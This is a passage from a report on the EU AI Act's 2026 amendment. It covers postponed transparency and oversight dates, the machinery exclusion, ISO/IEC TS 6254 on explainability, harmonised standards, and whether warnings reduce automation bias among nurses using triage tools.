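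| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | 2 August 2027 | Sector rules due to apply by 2 August 2028 |

The new dates apply to Articles 13 and 14. The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte confirms in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands. Formally, patients already have the right to an explanation, but the right applies only if the system is high-risk, and the rules that decide this do not apply until December 2027. A hospital could argue that it owes no explanations before then, and the amendment does not settle whether that argument is correct.

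If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a triage tool before the starting date, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A hospital that buys a triage tool in 2029 therefore cannot assume that the provider had to follow Articles 13 and 14.

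The Act has largely stopped applying to AI in machinery. Articles 13 and 14 no longer apply directly to a high-risk system that is part of a machine. Instead, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the separate EU law on machinery. Factory operators may get much the same protection, depending on rules the Commission has yet to adopt.

Medical devices remain within the Act. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) explains that machinery is the only type of product the amendment excluded, so high-risk medical devices must comply by 2 August 2028. Before then, the Commission can reduce their duties by limiting specific requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. The amended Act requires it to specify these cases by 2 August 2027, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*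 (2026) puts the deadline a year later.

If a triage tool is a medical device and also serves a purpose listed in Annex III, the provider follows the assessment procedure for medical devices. The amendment does not specify which of the two starting dates then applies, so preparing for the earlier one, December 2027, would be safer.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Systems used solely for quality control, convenience or better performance no longer count unless their failure would endanger health or safety. Software that inspects circuit boards for a missing part, as at the Siemens factory, would probably fall outside the definition if the boards went into office printers, but it might well qualify if they went into brakes, because a missed fault could injure someone.

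### The case for the delay and the case against

The main argument for postponement is that companies did not know what would satisfy the law. The European Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and guidance, and noted that some countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. They argued that without these, companies would face higher costs and might face different interpretations of the rules in different countries.

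In *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called on lawmakers to reject the change. EDRi argues that hospitals, employers and public services already use these systems, so postponing the safeguards leaves people unprotected for longer. It would have preferred the Commission to finish the standards and strengthen enforcement. It also objects to the treatment of machinery, because machinery law deals with physical safety and was not designed for systems that set the pace of work or monitor workers.

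The argument for delay is stronger for some duties than for others. A provider cannot easily tell how much transparency is "sufficient", or what it must do to keep a nurse aware of automation bias, so a standard would help with both. But a provider that has tested its triage tool on children and found it unreliable can report that today. With the delay, hospitals must wait or negotiate for information that providers could supply without a standard.

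EDRi's concern about machinery cannot be settled until the Commission adopts the new rules. The amendment calls for a level of protection consistent with the Act. An operator who gets a recommendation from a machine will lose little protection if the Commission copies the Act's requirements closely, but the gap EDRi fears will be real if the rules are late or cover only physical injury.

### ISO/IEC TS 6254

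In September 2025, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international document on explainability (ISO, 2025). It describes methods that can help groups including academia, industry, policy makers and end users meet their objectives for explanations of a machine learning model or AI system. It relates the methods to these objectives and to the stages of a system's life, from design to retirement.

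Organising methods by objective is sensible, because an explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another. A heatmap can help a developer discover that an X-ray model relies on a shortcut, but a patient who wants to challenge a diagnosis may not need a heatmap.

TS stands for technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing, or when experts may agree on a full international standard later but cannot yet. ISO's catalogue entry can confuse readers because it gives the document's type as a technical specification but its stage as "international standard published".

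A supplier might advertise that its triage tool "conforms to ISO/IEC TS 6254". The document offers guidance on which methods suit which objectives, so such a claim could at most show that the supplier had identified the users' needs and chosen methods to suit them. It could not show that the explanations are faithful to the tool's model, that the proposed urgency levels are right, or that nurses reject more wrong proposals when they see the explanations. A hospital would learn more by asking which objective the explanations were meant to achieve and how the supplier tested whether they achieved it.

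Conformity with an ISO technical specification would also carry no special weight under the EU AI Act. The Act gives that weight to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

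### European standards on transparency and oversight

In July 2026, the harmonised standards that should spell out requirements such as those in Articles 13 and 14 were still late, which is why lawmakers moved the dates. According to Orrick, the amendment also requires the Commission to request unified standards that cover both the Act and existing product law, so that a medical device maker could follow a single set.

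Providers do not have to use harmonised standards, but a provider that does not use them must document how it otherwise ensures that its system complies. This is difficult for the transparency and oversight requirements, because the provider must decide for itself what is enough to meet them, and an authority may later disagree.

A standard would end some of that uncertainty, but its value to users would depend on what it required. If it only required a system to display the main factors behind each output, a misleading SHAP chart would pass. A more useful standard would require the provider to report how often nurses followed the tool's right and wrong proposals, with and without the explanation. Meeting either standard would give a system the same legal presumption.

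### Can awareness of automation bias prevent it?

Article 14 requires only that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider might try to comply by displaying "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The experiments in earlier sections suggest that such a warning would achieve little.

The students in Skitka's flight simulation, the clinicians in Pavia and the Siemens workers with heatmaps all knew that the advice they received could be wrong. The students and clinicians still followed most of the wrong advice, while the Siemens workers overruled nearly all of the AI's errors. The workers had a quick way to check each recommendation, which the students and clinicians lacked or did not use.

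None of these experiments compared people who received a warning with people who did not, so a warning may have had some effect in all of them.

A warning can also do harm if it makes people distrust good and bad advice alike. Suppose a triage tool is right for 90 of 100 patients, and nurses follow 81 of its right proposals and 8 of its 10 wrong ones. After a stern warning, they follow 72 of the right proposals and 5 of the wrong ones. Assume that nurses who reject a wrong proposal choose the right triage level half the time, and that those who reject a right proposal always choose a wrong level. Correct decisions then fall from 82 to 74.5, even though the nurses show less automation bias.

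More specific information should work better. Beta blockers, a common type of heart drug, can keep the pulse slow in a patient who is bleeding internally, so a tool that relies on pulse may rate him as less urgent than he is. If 6 of the tool's 10 errors concern the 15 patients who take these drugs, a nurse who rechecks those 15 will review more than half of the errors and only 9 correct proposals. She can identify these patients from their medication lists. Articles 13 and 14 support this approach by requiring providers to disclose circumstances that affect accuracy and to enable overseers to understand the system's limitations. These requirements may do more to reduce overreliance than the clause that explicitly mentions automation bias.

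Evidence on training is more limited. Lay people in the dermatology trial read a tutorial on the signs of melanoma, yet persuasive text still led many of them to accept wrong diagnoses. The Swedish operators generally ignored a chart of the model's past accuracy even after researchers had explained it. Neither the tutorial, which covered the disease, nor the explanation, which covered the chart, gave people practice at catching the system's errors. To test whether such practice helps, researchers could randomly assign nurses to receive a written warning, work through cases in which the tool fails and learn the right answers, or do neither. They would then count how often each group followed the tool's right and wrong proposals on new cases.

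The Act's general rule on training has become weaker. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026, they have had to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort, which is an overstatement because the old wording already asked only for best efforts. Lawmakers argued that a strict duty did not suit many organisations and burdened small companies.

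The Act also divides responsibility for automation bias awkwardly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that its focus on providers neglects causes that lie in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. They question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk directly, and propose that harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. In an emergency department, for example, the software company can write a good warning about the bias, but the hospital decides how much time a nurse has for each patient.

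The Act may nevertheless allow authorities to ask for more than a warning. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, to ensure that they meet all the requirements in this part of the law, including Article 14. An authority could therefore ask a provider to show that nurses using its triage tool notice wrong proposals, and to report how many they miss. The provider could object that Article 14 requires only that overseers have the means to do their job, not that they do it well.
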